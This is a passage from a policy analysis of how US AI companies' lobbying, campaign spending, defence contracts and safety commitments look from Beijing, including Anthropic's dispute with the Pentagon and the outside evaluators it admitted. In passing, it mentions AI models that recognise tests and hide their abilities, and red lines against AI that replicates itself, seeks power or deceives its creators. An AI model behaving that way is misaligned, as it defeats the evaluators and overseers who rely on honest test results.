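| Economic monitoring | 5 | Census questions about AI use | Neither |

Anthropic's security requests count as race requests here because the company argued that the theft of even one frontier model could undermine the export controls. Its energy requests also count as race requests because it wanted the United States to "maintain its competitive edge". Testing counts as neither a race request nor a cooperation request, since American officials would do it at home without any rival taking part.

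Other people could reasonably classify these requests differently. The testing requests could count as groundwork for cooperation, because two governments cannot enforce a shared limit on AI unless they can measure what a model can do. They could equally count as race requests, because Anthropic justified them partly by citing China's efforts to build AI with military uses. Someone who accepts the case for negotiating from a lead could put export controls in both categories.

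| How the requests are classified | Cooperation | Race | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the first table | 0 | 17 | 0 | 13 |
| Testing as cooperation | 4 | 17 | 0 | 9 |
| Testing as race | 0 | 21 | 0 | 9 |
| Export controls as both | 0 | 13 | 4 | 13 |
| Testing as cooperation, export controls as both | 4 | 13 | 4 | 9 |

Export controls have to stay at least partly in the race column, because Anthropic headed that part of its submission "Hardening export controls to widen the U.S. AI lead". The security requests belong there less clearly, since a stolen model is dangerous whoever steals it. Moving those eight requests to "neither" would cut the race total in the first row from 17 to 9. The count also gives a census question the same weight as a ban on a chip worth billions of dollars in sales. The narrow result that holds under every classification is that Anthropic asked for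 nothing in which China would take part.

### Campaign money

Political campaign groups are easier to interpret than federal lobbying reports, because they announce which side they are on. AI developers, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to industry-affiliated groups for the 2026 midterm elections by late September, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). (The Center campaigns for stricter limits on such money.)

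The largest network is Leading the Future, which started in August 2025 with $100 million in promised funding (Fortune, 2025). It consists mainly of super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. It supports light regulation and a single set of national AI rules that overrides state laws. Transformer reported that the network also promised at its launch to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority", so it used the race message to argue for lighter regulation.

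The main committee had raised $75.5 million by 31 March 2026, according to Federal Election Commission filings and Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, had given $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, had given $12.5 million each. In April, the network announced a total of more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Outsiders cannot fully check this total because the network includes a non-profit, Build American AI, that does not have to name its donors.

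The opposing network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Dario Amodei gave it $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that Anthropic gave millions more to an associated non-profit, Public First Action, on condition that the money not be spent on elections.

The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including, by Sledge's count, $21.3 million on a single congressional candidate, Alex Bores. Bores, a New York state legislator, had co-written the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law. Leading the Future opposed him and Public First supported him. He lost in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result was hardly a victory for light regulation.

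By November the industry's support had become a liability. Leading the Future spent $4.8 million backing Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina, more than it spent on any other competitive general-election race. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline" and won (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures the same night. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats over the election cycle.

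Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, which tracks the filings of the network of that name, counts $37.6 million spent directly for or against candidates. Half of the money supported Republicans and 28% supported Democrats. The remaining 22% opposed Bores, a Democrat and the only candidate the network spent against.

These donations are good evidence of the donors' views on American regulation but poor evidence of their views on an agreement with China, because the two networks were fighting over domestic rules. The Brockmans also gave their own money, not OpenAI's. Still, OpenAI's president was one of the largest donors to a campaign for lighter regulation while OpenAI was moving towards shared standards on slowing down. In October, Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working, criticizing its results but not its goal.

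### What the government adopted

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, called for removing regulatory barriers, building AI infrastructure faster, discouraging state AI laws and buying more AI for the government, especially the military. In *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, Anthropic wrote that many of the recommendations, including those on energy and permits, reflected its own submission, but it still wanted strict export controls and transparency rules. Axios' *What we're hearing on the AI action plan* (2025) described looser export controls as a key part of the plan, although the law firm Arnold & Porter's outline, *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), also lists a section on enforcing and expanding those controls.

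Anthropic did better in November 2026. A new rule that took effect on the 19th requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month. It targets chip rentals abroad, which Anthropic and Amodei had both complained about.

| Request | Who made it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Faster permits for power and data centres | All four companies | The Action Plan adopted it |
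| More government use of AI | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | The Action Plan adopted it |
| Overriding state AI laws | OpenAI, Google | The Senate removed a moratorium from a bill by 99 votes to 1; the Action Plan discouraged state laws |
| Closing China's access to chips abroad | Anthropic | The November 2026 rule |
| International pacing of AI | Anthropic, OpenAI | Trump rejected global regulation; talks with China began |

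The clearest defeat for the race message was the Senate's almost unanimous vote to leave states free to pass their own AI laws. Companies had argued that differing state laws would help China, and Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Lobbying on AI safety regulations* (2025) records that Google and Meta supported federal rules that would override those laws. The race message has worked best for measures the administration could take alone and at little political risk, such as speeding up permits.

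Officials have been much less receptive to the calls for pacing. Scott Bessent ruled out a pause before Amodei's September essay. Earlier in 2026, according to Transformer, he described the real threat to AI safety as "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard". Ten days after the essay, Trump rejected global regulation at the United Nations.

Amodei had ranked possible agreements with China by difficulty, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He thought the easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require tests before release, perhaps through a global standards body, and the hardest would limit how fast AI can improve itself. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in late September restricts nothing, so it falls short of all three. It is still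 a real result for the cooperation message, and it came within weeks. Trump's safety pact in October also came within weeks, but it is voluntary and its signatories are American companies.

### Who persuaded whom

The companies' March 2025 submissions could have influenced the details of the Action Plan but not its purpose, because Trump had already made AI dominance the government's aim in an executive order of 23 January. Anthropic sent its submission six weeks after the order, and OpenAI and Google sent theirs seven weeks after it. OpenAI quoted the order on the first page of its submission.

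But companies had been making the argument for much longer. Transformer traces American fears of an AI race to China's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones. In 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, called for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment and a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) found a similar sequence in Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, where industry witnesses linked unrestricted AI development to American values and several senators then did the same.

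*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) goes further and compares the technology industry to earlier interest groups that exaggerated foreign threats for their own benefit. It relies on Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who also co-wrote the research behind Transformer's history, so the two sources are not independent.

Several facts count against this account, some of them from Transformer's own history. China's 2017 plan was real, and defence officials reacted to it immediately. When Altman told American intelligence officials that year that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions from the government, one of them concluded that it was a sales pitch. Biden's officials imposed the broad chip controls a month before ChatGPT appeared, and against Nvidia's interests. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* found that industry commenters cited significantly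 less evidence than most other groups, which complicates the idea that companies capture regulators by knowing more than the regulators do.

People have also moved between government and industry, which makes it harder to tell where an idea began. Transformer, citing WIRED, names Tarun Chhabra among the officials connected with the 2022 controls. He later defended chip controls before the Senate as an Anthropic employee, so in his case the policy came before the company's lobbying. In the other direction, Sriram Krishnan came to the White House from Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael Kratsios came from the AI company Scale AI.

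On this evidence, companies probably did not create Washington's wish to beat China, but they helped decide which policies would count as beating it. The same wish led Biden's officials to restrict chips and Trump's to promote exports, and companies backed each policy. Supporters of pacing have had to overcome both that wish and an economic worry unrelated to China. Spending on AI could equal 2.5% of American output next year, as Martin noted, so a slowdown would affect much more than the AI companies.

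### What a rival can conclude

Beijing has to prepare for what the United States will do, and a company's intentions matter to it only as far as they affect that. Suppose a Chinese official is completely certain that an American company sincerely wants both tighter chip controls and a pacing agreement. Judging by past results, he gives the controls a 50% chance of becoming policy within a year and the agreement a 10% chance. If the two are independent, the chance that he will face new controls and no agreement is 0.5 × 0.9 = 45%. The chance of an agreement without new controls is 0.1 × 0.5 = 5%. He should spend far more effort preparing for the first, and doing so implies no doubt about the company's honesty. (The percentages are invented, and a few years of American policy are too short a record to estimate them well.)

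The imbalance also affects arguments inside China. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House released the Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails, Transformer reports.

Lobbying success is a poor guide to a company's character. A company reveals little about itself by asking for faster permits from an administration that already wants them. Asking the same administration for an international limit on AI might annoy officials who award contracts and control exports, and a company that only wanted to win would have less reason to take that risk. But a company can also safely ask for a limit that is sure to be rejected, since it will never have to comply. Beijing could more easily tell whether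 a company sincerely wanted a limit if the company lobbied for a specific bill or draft agreement that had some chance of passing.

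## Defence and intelligence contracts as evidence of a company's position

A Chinese official who wants firmer evidence than lobbying can look at what AI companies sell to the American armed forces and intelligence agencies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all done such work while their leaders were calling for international cooperation on safety. The argument for trusting the contracts over the speeches has three premises:

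1. Anyone can see the contracts, whereas a company's private plans are hidden.
2. A contract binds the company, and a speech does not.
3. The work strengthens the armed forces that China would face in a war.

The argument that Beijing should judge a company by its military sales also depends on a fourth premise, that a company that wanted an agreement with China would be less likely to take military contracts.

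### What the companies agreed to

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses of its models. OpenAI then dropped the general ban and kept a narrower one on developing weapons. Over the next eighteen months, all the leading American developers made arrangements with the military.

| Date | Company | Arrangement | Ceiling | Stated use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Anthropic | Claude on classified government networks | Not published | Intelligence analysis, planning, cyber operations |
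| November 2024 | Meta | Permission for defence agencies and contractors to use its Llama models | None, since the models are free | National security work |
| November 2024 | Anthropic | Claude through the software company Palantir and Amazon's cloud | Not published | Analysing data for intelligence and defence agencies |
| December 2024 | OpenAI | Partnership with the weapons maker Anduril | Not published | Defence against drones |
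| June 2025 | OpenAI | Pentagon award | $200 million | Prototypes for combat and office work |
| July 2025 | Anthropic, Google, xAI | Pentagon awards | $200 million each | AI agents for combat, intelligence and office work |

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) made the 2025 awards. Its head, Doug Matty, said in the announcement of the July round that AI was helping the military "maintain strategic advantage over our adversaries" (CDAO, 2025).

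For most of the companies, $200 million was a small sum. It equalled 2% of the $10 billion in annual revenue that OpenAI claimed, according to Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025), and the Pentagon initially committed just under $2 million of it. Anthropic's annualised revenue passed $5 billion in August 2025, so its two-year award could add about 2% a year. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was taking in $200 million in little more than a day. Google's parent company took in $350 billion in 2024, so the full amount was less than 0.1% of its revenue. xAI was the exception, because it reportedly expected only about $500 million in revenue for 2025.

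The companies probably hoped to gain more than the maximum value of their contracts. OpenAI used its award to launch OpenAI for Government, an initiative for selling to the rest of the public sector.

### Whether the contracts are visible and binding

Outsiders can more easily learn that a contract exists than what it is for. The Pentagon said OpenAI would work on problems in "both warfighting and enterprise domains". OpenAI (2025) described the same award as a way to improve administration, and mentioned health care for service members, purchasing data and cyber defence. China Daily's website carried Reuters' *OpenAI wins $200 million US defense contract* (2025), so Chinese readers could see the Pentagon's version.

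Classified work is harder to follow. Media reports in early 2026 linked Anthropic's technology to the American operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The Washington Times (2026) reported that by March the military was also using Claude in the war against Iran. A Chinese official could not have predicted either from the award announcements.

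The contracts also bind the companies less than one might expect. The Pentagon promised OpenAI about 1% of its contract's headline figure. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the military switch suppliers if it disliked Anthropic's terms, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

Limits on how the military may use a model are harder still to enforce. According to the same order, Anthropic cannot see what the Pentagon asks Claude to do, and cannot alter or shut down a model after delivering it. If Anthropic promised Beijing that the Pentagon would not use Claude for some purpose, Anthropic could not check whether the promise was being kept.

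The third premise is the best supported. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, listed intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among Claude's military uses. (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.) Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon even allowed offensive cyber operations. These uses could help the United States against China, so Beijing has good reason to treat the contracts as evidence of American capability. Whether they are also evidence of what a company wants depends on the fourth premise.

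### Whether a cooperative company would refuse the work

An AI company can believe that its country should be well defended and that it and its rival country should both limit AI, just as governments negotiate arms control treaties while keeping their armies. The company may also accept defence contracts because it expects officials to take safety advice more readily from a supplier than from a critic. But a company that wants a lead first and an agreement later would also accept the contracts without hesitation.

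The official from the earlier example thought that 300 of 1,000 companies would accept verified limits on their AI. Suppose he expects 80% of those companies to take a Pentagon contract, along with 95% of the other 700. Then 240 willing companies and 665 unwilling ones would hold contracts, so learning that a company had one would lower his estimate of the chance that it was willing from 30% to about 27%. Learning that a company had turned down all military work would change his estimate much more, raising it to 63%, because 60 willing companies and only 35 unwilling ones would do that.

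These percentages are invented, but a real official faces a similar difficulty. All four developers that the Pentagon chose for contracts in 2025 accepted, so the official cannot use the awards to tell Anthropic's intentions from xAI's.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for two purposes, though it wanted to keep the rest of the work. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the two sides discussed putting Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform in autumn 2025, and the Pentagon insisted on "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a person involved.

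On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Amodei three days to drop both restrictions on the use of Claude. If Amodei refused, Hegseth said, he would either declare Anthropic a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work, or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. He added that the Pentagon had many other vendors and that none had raised such concerns.

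Amodei refused two days later. He wrote that mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values. He pointed out that current law lets the government buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. He considered today's models too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. He also noted that Hegseth's two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential.

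On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do any business with the company. Until then, the government had used the supply-chain risk label only for companies from adversary countries, such as Huawei, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Pentagon formally designates Anthropic as supply-chain risk*. But the Pentagon kept negotiating. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received formal notice of the designation, under secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract and said, "we are very close here".

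Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. She struck down one designation and blocked both Trump's ban and the order to contractors, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

An appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. Bot Mutiny quotes the majority as saying the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority accepted that Anthropic had good intentions, but said the company shapes how each new version of Claude behaves and the Pentagon could treat that as a risk. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had meant the law for sabotage and deception, and that Anthropic had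 enforced its terms openly.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the court would probably agree. The second designation still keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain.

### How other companies responded

OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon hours after the government punished Anthropic, according to *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (Huamani, 2026). In a memo to his staff, Amodei called the safeguards in that deal "safety theater". He apologised for the memo's tone after it leaked, but also wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that OpenAI itself had later described the deal as confusing. OpenAI revised the deal during the dispute, according to *Pentagon Labels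 Anthropic a Supply-Chain Risk as OpenAI Revises Defense AI Deal*. Google's classified agreement followed in April.

The docket in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs supporting Anthropic from employees of OpenAI and Google, writing in a personal capacity, and from four technology trade groups. Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reports that Microsoft's lawyers concluded the company could keep working with Anthropic outside defence, and that the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin expected little disruption because it did not depend on any one AI supplier.

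The speed of OpenAI's deal may matter more to Beijing than the briefs. If the Pentagon can find another frontier developer within hours, one company's refusal does very little to limit what the American military can do with AI.

### What a foreign rival can learn from the refusal

Anthropic had a fair idea of what might happen if it refused, because Hegseth had made his threats two days earlier. The company says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, which would be at least ten times the ceiling of its 2025 award. It made that claim while suing, when a large loss helped its case, so the true figure may be lower. Even a tenth of the claimed loss would be a serious sacrifice for two contract terms.

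Anthropic's refusal is good evidence that it will keep to a stated limit under heavy pressure from its own government. This should matter to the Chinese government, since an AI agreement would be worth little if American companies gave way whenever Washington pressed them. The refusal is much weaker evidence that Anthropic would accept limits alongside China, because a company that only wanted to beat China could have insisted on the same two exceptions.

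The surveillance exception protects Americans, and Amodei said he supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence, which would include spying on China. He objected to autonomous weapons mainly because he considered current models unreliable, and he offered to help the Pentagon improve them. He wrote that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense". After an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation abroad, Amodei assured the Pentagon that the company did not object to it.

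Amodei also said in his statement that Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue to cut off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. That is more than it could have earned from the 2025 award. He presented the decision as a defence of America's lead, and Beijing would find this sacrifice less reassuring. By the test for costly signals, it makes the race message more believable, since a company that cared only about revenue would have kept the customers.

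The two courts also disagreed about what the government was punishing, which affects how much weight Anthropic's public statements deserve. Lin found that it was the company's criticism. The appeals court found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because the company supported AI regulation. If Lin is right, a company can be punished heavily for speaking up about AI safety in Washington, and Beijing could take its statements somewhat more seriously because of that risk. However, the criticism in this case was about how the American military uses AI, and a company might be punished differently, or not at all, for advocating talks with China.

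### The view from Beijing

The Chinese government openly encourages civilian companies and the armed forces to share technology, under a policy called military-civil fusion. An official in that system could easily take the American contracts for the same thing. CDAO describes its policy as a "commercial-first approach" to adopting AI, and it gave its awards to the companies that build the most capable American models.

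American officials already draw conclusions from the military ties of Chinese companies. The Pentagon designates some of them "Chinese Military Companies", and Amodei mentioned that several of these were among the firms Anthropic cut off. If military ties are enough to make a Chinese developer untrustworthy, Beijing can apply the same standard to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. In both countries, military ties are a reasonable guide to which companies could strengthen the other side's military, but they are poor evidence of a company's intentions. A Chinese developer that works for the army, for example, might also want limits on AI.

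The American and Chinese systems differ in how far a company can resist the government. Anthropic publicly defied Defence Secretary Hegseth, took him to court and won one of its two cases. A Chinese company could hardly do the same. But an official in Beijing would also notice that Hegseth threatened to compel Anthropic to hand over Claude, and that the appeals court largely deferred to him.

Anthropic kept doing a lot for the government that had blacklisted it. In March, Amodei offered the Pentagon continued use of Anthropic's models at nominal cost until it could replace them, and wrote that the company had "much more in common" with the Pentagon than differences. By April, according to news reports cited in Lin's order, the National Security Agency, which spies on foreign communications, had begun using Claude Mythos Preview, the model that Beijing privately feared.

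An American company could make its military work more reassuring by asking for a contract term that a company bent on winning the AI race would not want. The term could, for example, require the Pentagon to give up access to any model that broke a future agreement with China on limiting AI. It would restrict nothing until the two governments reached such an agreement. After what happened to Anthropic, though, a company would have to expect trouble just for proposing the term, so its willingness to propose it would be better evidence of its position than anything in the contracts so far.

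## What companies have done for cooperation and what it cost them

Companies' calls for cooperation have to meet the same test as their calls to win the race. An official in Beijing would want to know what the companies have done to support cooperation, what they lost by doing it, who can check it and how easily they could undo it. Anthropic lost a great deal of business by refusing the Pentagon, but the two contract terms it was defending had nothing to do with China.

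### Talks with Chinese experts

Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere met Chinese experts in Geneva in July and October 2023. The meetings stayed secret until the Financial Times reported them in January 2024, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies*. The Chinese participants came from Tsinghua University and state-backed institutions. ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu did not take part, and a mediation group that specialises in conflict regions led the talks, according to Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'*. Google DeepMind received a briefing but did not attend, DailyAI reported.

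The three companies gave up a few days of staff time and risked some criticism in Washington, though that risk was small because governments knew about the meetings. A company that only wanted to win might well have attended too, just to learn how much the Chinese experts knew.

Scientists lead the best-known series of talks, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). They met in Oxford in 2023, Beijing and Venice in 2024, and Shanghai in July 2025, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world*. *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao among the signatories. In Beijing, participants agreed on red lines against AI that can replicate itself, improve itself, seek power or deceive its creators. The Venice statement, published in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, would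 require developers to show their own country's authorities that their systems will not cross those lines. The line on self-improvement would be expensive for OpenAI and Anthropic, which now use AI for much of their AI research, but the scientists who signed cannot commit either company to it.

American and Chinese companies have also worked together directly. In September 2024 Microsoft, Google and Meta joined Ant Group, Tencent and Baidu to develop security standards for language models, covering problems such as data leaks and tampering, according to GZERO Media's *American and Chinese companies set new standards*. Every company that sells AI wants to prevent those problems, whatever it thinks about the race.

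The widest recent participation was in a scientific exchange on AI safety that Singapore's government held on 18 and 19 May 2026. The resulting report, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), lists contributors from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta, and from Alibaba, ByteDance, Ant Group and Huawei, all of whom contributed as individuals. They agreed on research priorities such as better tests of AI's hacking abilities and shared reporting of serious AI-enabled cyber incidents. The report argues that agreeing on such priorities, and sharing much of what researchers learn, serves everyone "at little to no competitive cost". Because rivals give up so little by doing this work, they can do it in the middle of a race, and their participation reveals little about their companies' intentions.

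The talks may matter more as a way to reach Chinese officials. Yao and Xue Lan, both of Tsinghua, sat on the Singapore steering committee, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes Xue as an important outside adviser to China's cabinet, the State Council. Xue may therefore pass on to the government what American researchers tell him about safety problems.

A September 2026 column in Jewish World Review reported that Chinese and Western groups had held about a dozen unofficial or semi-official discussions since 2023. Singer (2026), who convenes track-two talks for Carnegie, argued in May that there would never be a good time for AI diplomacy between the United States and China, but 2026 was much better than 2024. In June, executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had lunch with G7 leaders, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.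 The lunch does not count as cooperation with a rival because China is not a G7 member.

### What private talks can convey

As the model of two audiences suggested, private talks are better suited to technical questions than to promises. One good subject, which the Singapore report raises, is AI models that recognise a test and hide what they can do. Developers in both countries need to solve this problem, and each side would benefit from knowing which tests have failed for the other.

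People in a private meeting can also ask questions. A Chinese expert who reads that OpenAI may slow down cannot tell whether the company means using less computing power, running fewer experiments or releasing models later. Over two days in Geneva, he can ask which it means and how an outsider would check. Either side can also suggest a limit, hear the objections and drop the idea without either government having to reject it publicly.

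*International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) describes such meetings as a promising way to reduce large-scale risks from AI and uses research on track-two diplomacy to advise organisers. Its argument is based on the meetings' usefulness, so it holds even if attendance proves nothing about sincerity.

### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments had organised. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and one Chinese developer, Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai. Four more companies joined later, two of them Chinese.

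Each signatory promised to publish a safety policy before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The policy had to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable and explain how the company would keep risks below them. Signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

As written, this comes closer to a shared limit than anything else that both American and Chinese developers have signed. But each company chooses its own thresholds, no inspector checks them, and there is no penalty for breaking the commitments. By March 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had published a policy, according to METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, but none of the three Chinese signatories had. In August 2025, Time reported that sixty British lawmakers had accused Google of breaking the commitments because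 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published detailed safety information only weeks later. Google said it was keeping its commitments.

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department put Zhipu, a Chinese company that had signed an agreement alongside American companies, on its Entity List for allegedly helping to modernise China's armed forces. The list restricts exports to the companies on it. The American signatories had no power to prevent this. Still, a Chinese developer deciding whether to join the next agreement would notice that signing the last one had not helped Zhipu in Washington.

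### The pause that Anthropic no longer promises

Anthropic had made a stronger promise before Seoul. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, it promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind their capabilities. This promise did not depend on what other companies did. It was an example of what signalling theorists call tying hands, because anyone could hold the company to the text.

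In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that such commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead. The argument is respectable and fits what Amodei has since written about coordination, but competitors were also racing in 2023, when Anthropic made the commitments. They were informative only because keeping them could put Anthropic at a disadvantage, and Anthropic withdrew them when that looked more likely.

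For Beijing, the change means that Anthropic's published promises are less reliable than they looked, since the company can rewrite them. But a company that will slow down only if others do is also describing the kind of deal a treaty could provide, which could in principle include Chinese developers. The first point is better supported, because Anthropic has already rewritten a promise but has not named Chinese companies or the terms that would make it pause.

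### Embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Amodei promised to admit embedded evaluators to Anthropic. ABC News reported that they would have offices, access badges and company laptops. Amodei wrote that they would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess both its training process and its finished models. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun work. The biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture were also evaluating the company.

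Anthropic's new arrangement gives METR more access than it had before. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 at the start of September, it had ten business days to test the model, relied mainly on information that Anthropic supplied, and let Anthropic review and edit the summary. Under the new arrangement, six METR employees work on site and Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), though it can still make them remove sensitive details (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

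METR has already used this freedom. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, though it based this on what it expected from future models. The arrangement has a disadvantage for Anthropic, because a public disagreement with an evaluator is awkward for a company about to sell shares.

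A leak of trade secrets would do a company more harm, and Anthropic has protected itself against one. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing.

A British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic for the rest of METR's report. White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, replied for the company on 4 December that it could not provide the unredacted report or the omitted information. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off. If legislators in an allied country cannot see the evidence, Chinese officials cannot either, and they have to decide whether to trust METR without it.

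SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that even Americans should not rely on METR to check Anthropic, because it has too few staff and only as much authority as Anthropic chooses to give it. The essay quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, adds that the government requires banks to accept supervisors, whom Amodei cites as a precedent. He also asks who pays the evaluators, and fears that they will end up applying for much better-paid jobs at Anthropic.

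METR accepts no pay for its assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, which is a good answer to concerns that money could influence them. But METR has no authority to stop Anthropic from ending the arrangement whenever it likes, although doing so would be public and embarrassing for Anthropic. A law requiring evaluators, which Amodei wants, would remove that option.

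Beijing also has reason for doubt because METR belongs to a US government AI safety consortium and a California cybersecurity task force, and works with Britain's AI Security Institute. These ties would reassure a US senator, but a Chinese official could easily see METR as part of the American system. Anthropic could take a modest step to address this by admitting an evaluator from Singapore alongside METR.

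Other companies now have their own reasons to admit outsiders. On 29 September, Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and three other company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for external auditors and independent safety committees on company boards (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*). The accord is voluntary, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Anthropic deserves some credit for committing itself more than two weeks earlier.

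Suppose the Chinese official from the earlier examples expects 90% of companies willing to accept verified limits to admit evaluators on Anthropic's terms, and 70% of unwilling companies to do the same, because evaluators also please investors and the White House. Seeing Anthropic admit evaluators would then raise his estimate of the chance that it would accept verified limits from 30% to about 36%. The estimate rose to 72% in the example where China trusted the inspectors.

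### Anthropic's later steps

In November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had begun to follow his proposed AI law voluntarily. He called its actions "first steps" that the company hoped to formalise over time. Until then, Anthropic can reverse them more easily than it could reverse the written promise it dropped in February.

Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) says he thinks Anthropic only sometimes does the right thing when that requires a sacrifice, and that circumstances sometimes force its decision. He also points out that Amodei’s essay supports three bills aimed at restraining China, including a Chip Security bill.

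Amodei's case for pacing makes the sacrifice look even smaller. In September he wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead". This was a sensible way to persuade Washington, but to Beijing it means that Anthropic does not expect pacing to require the United States to give up anything China wants it to.

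### A postponed share sale and a lawsuit

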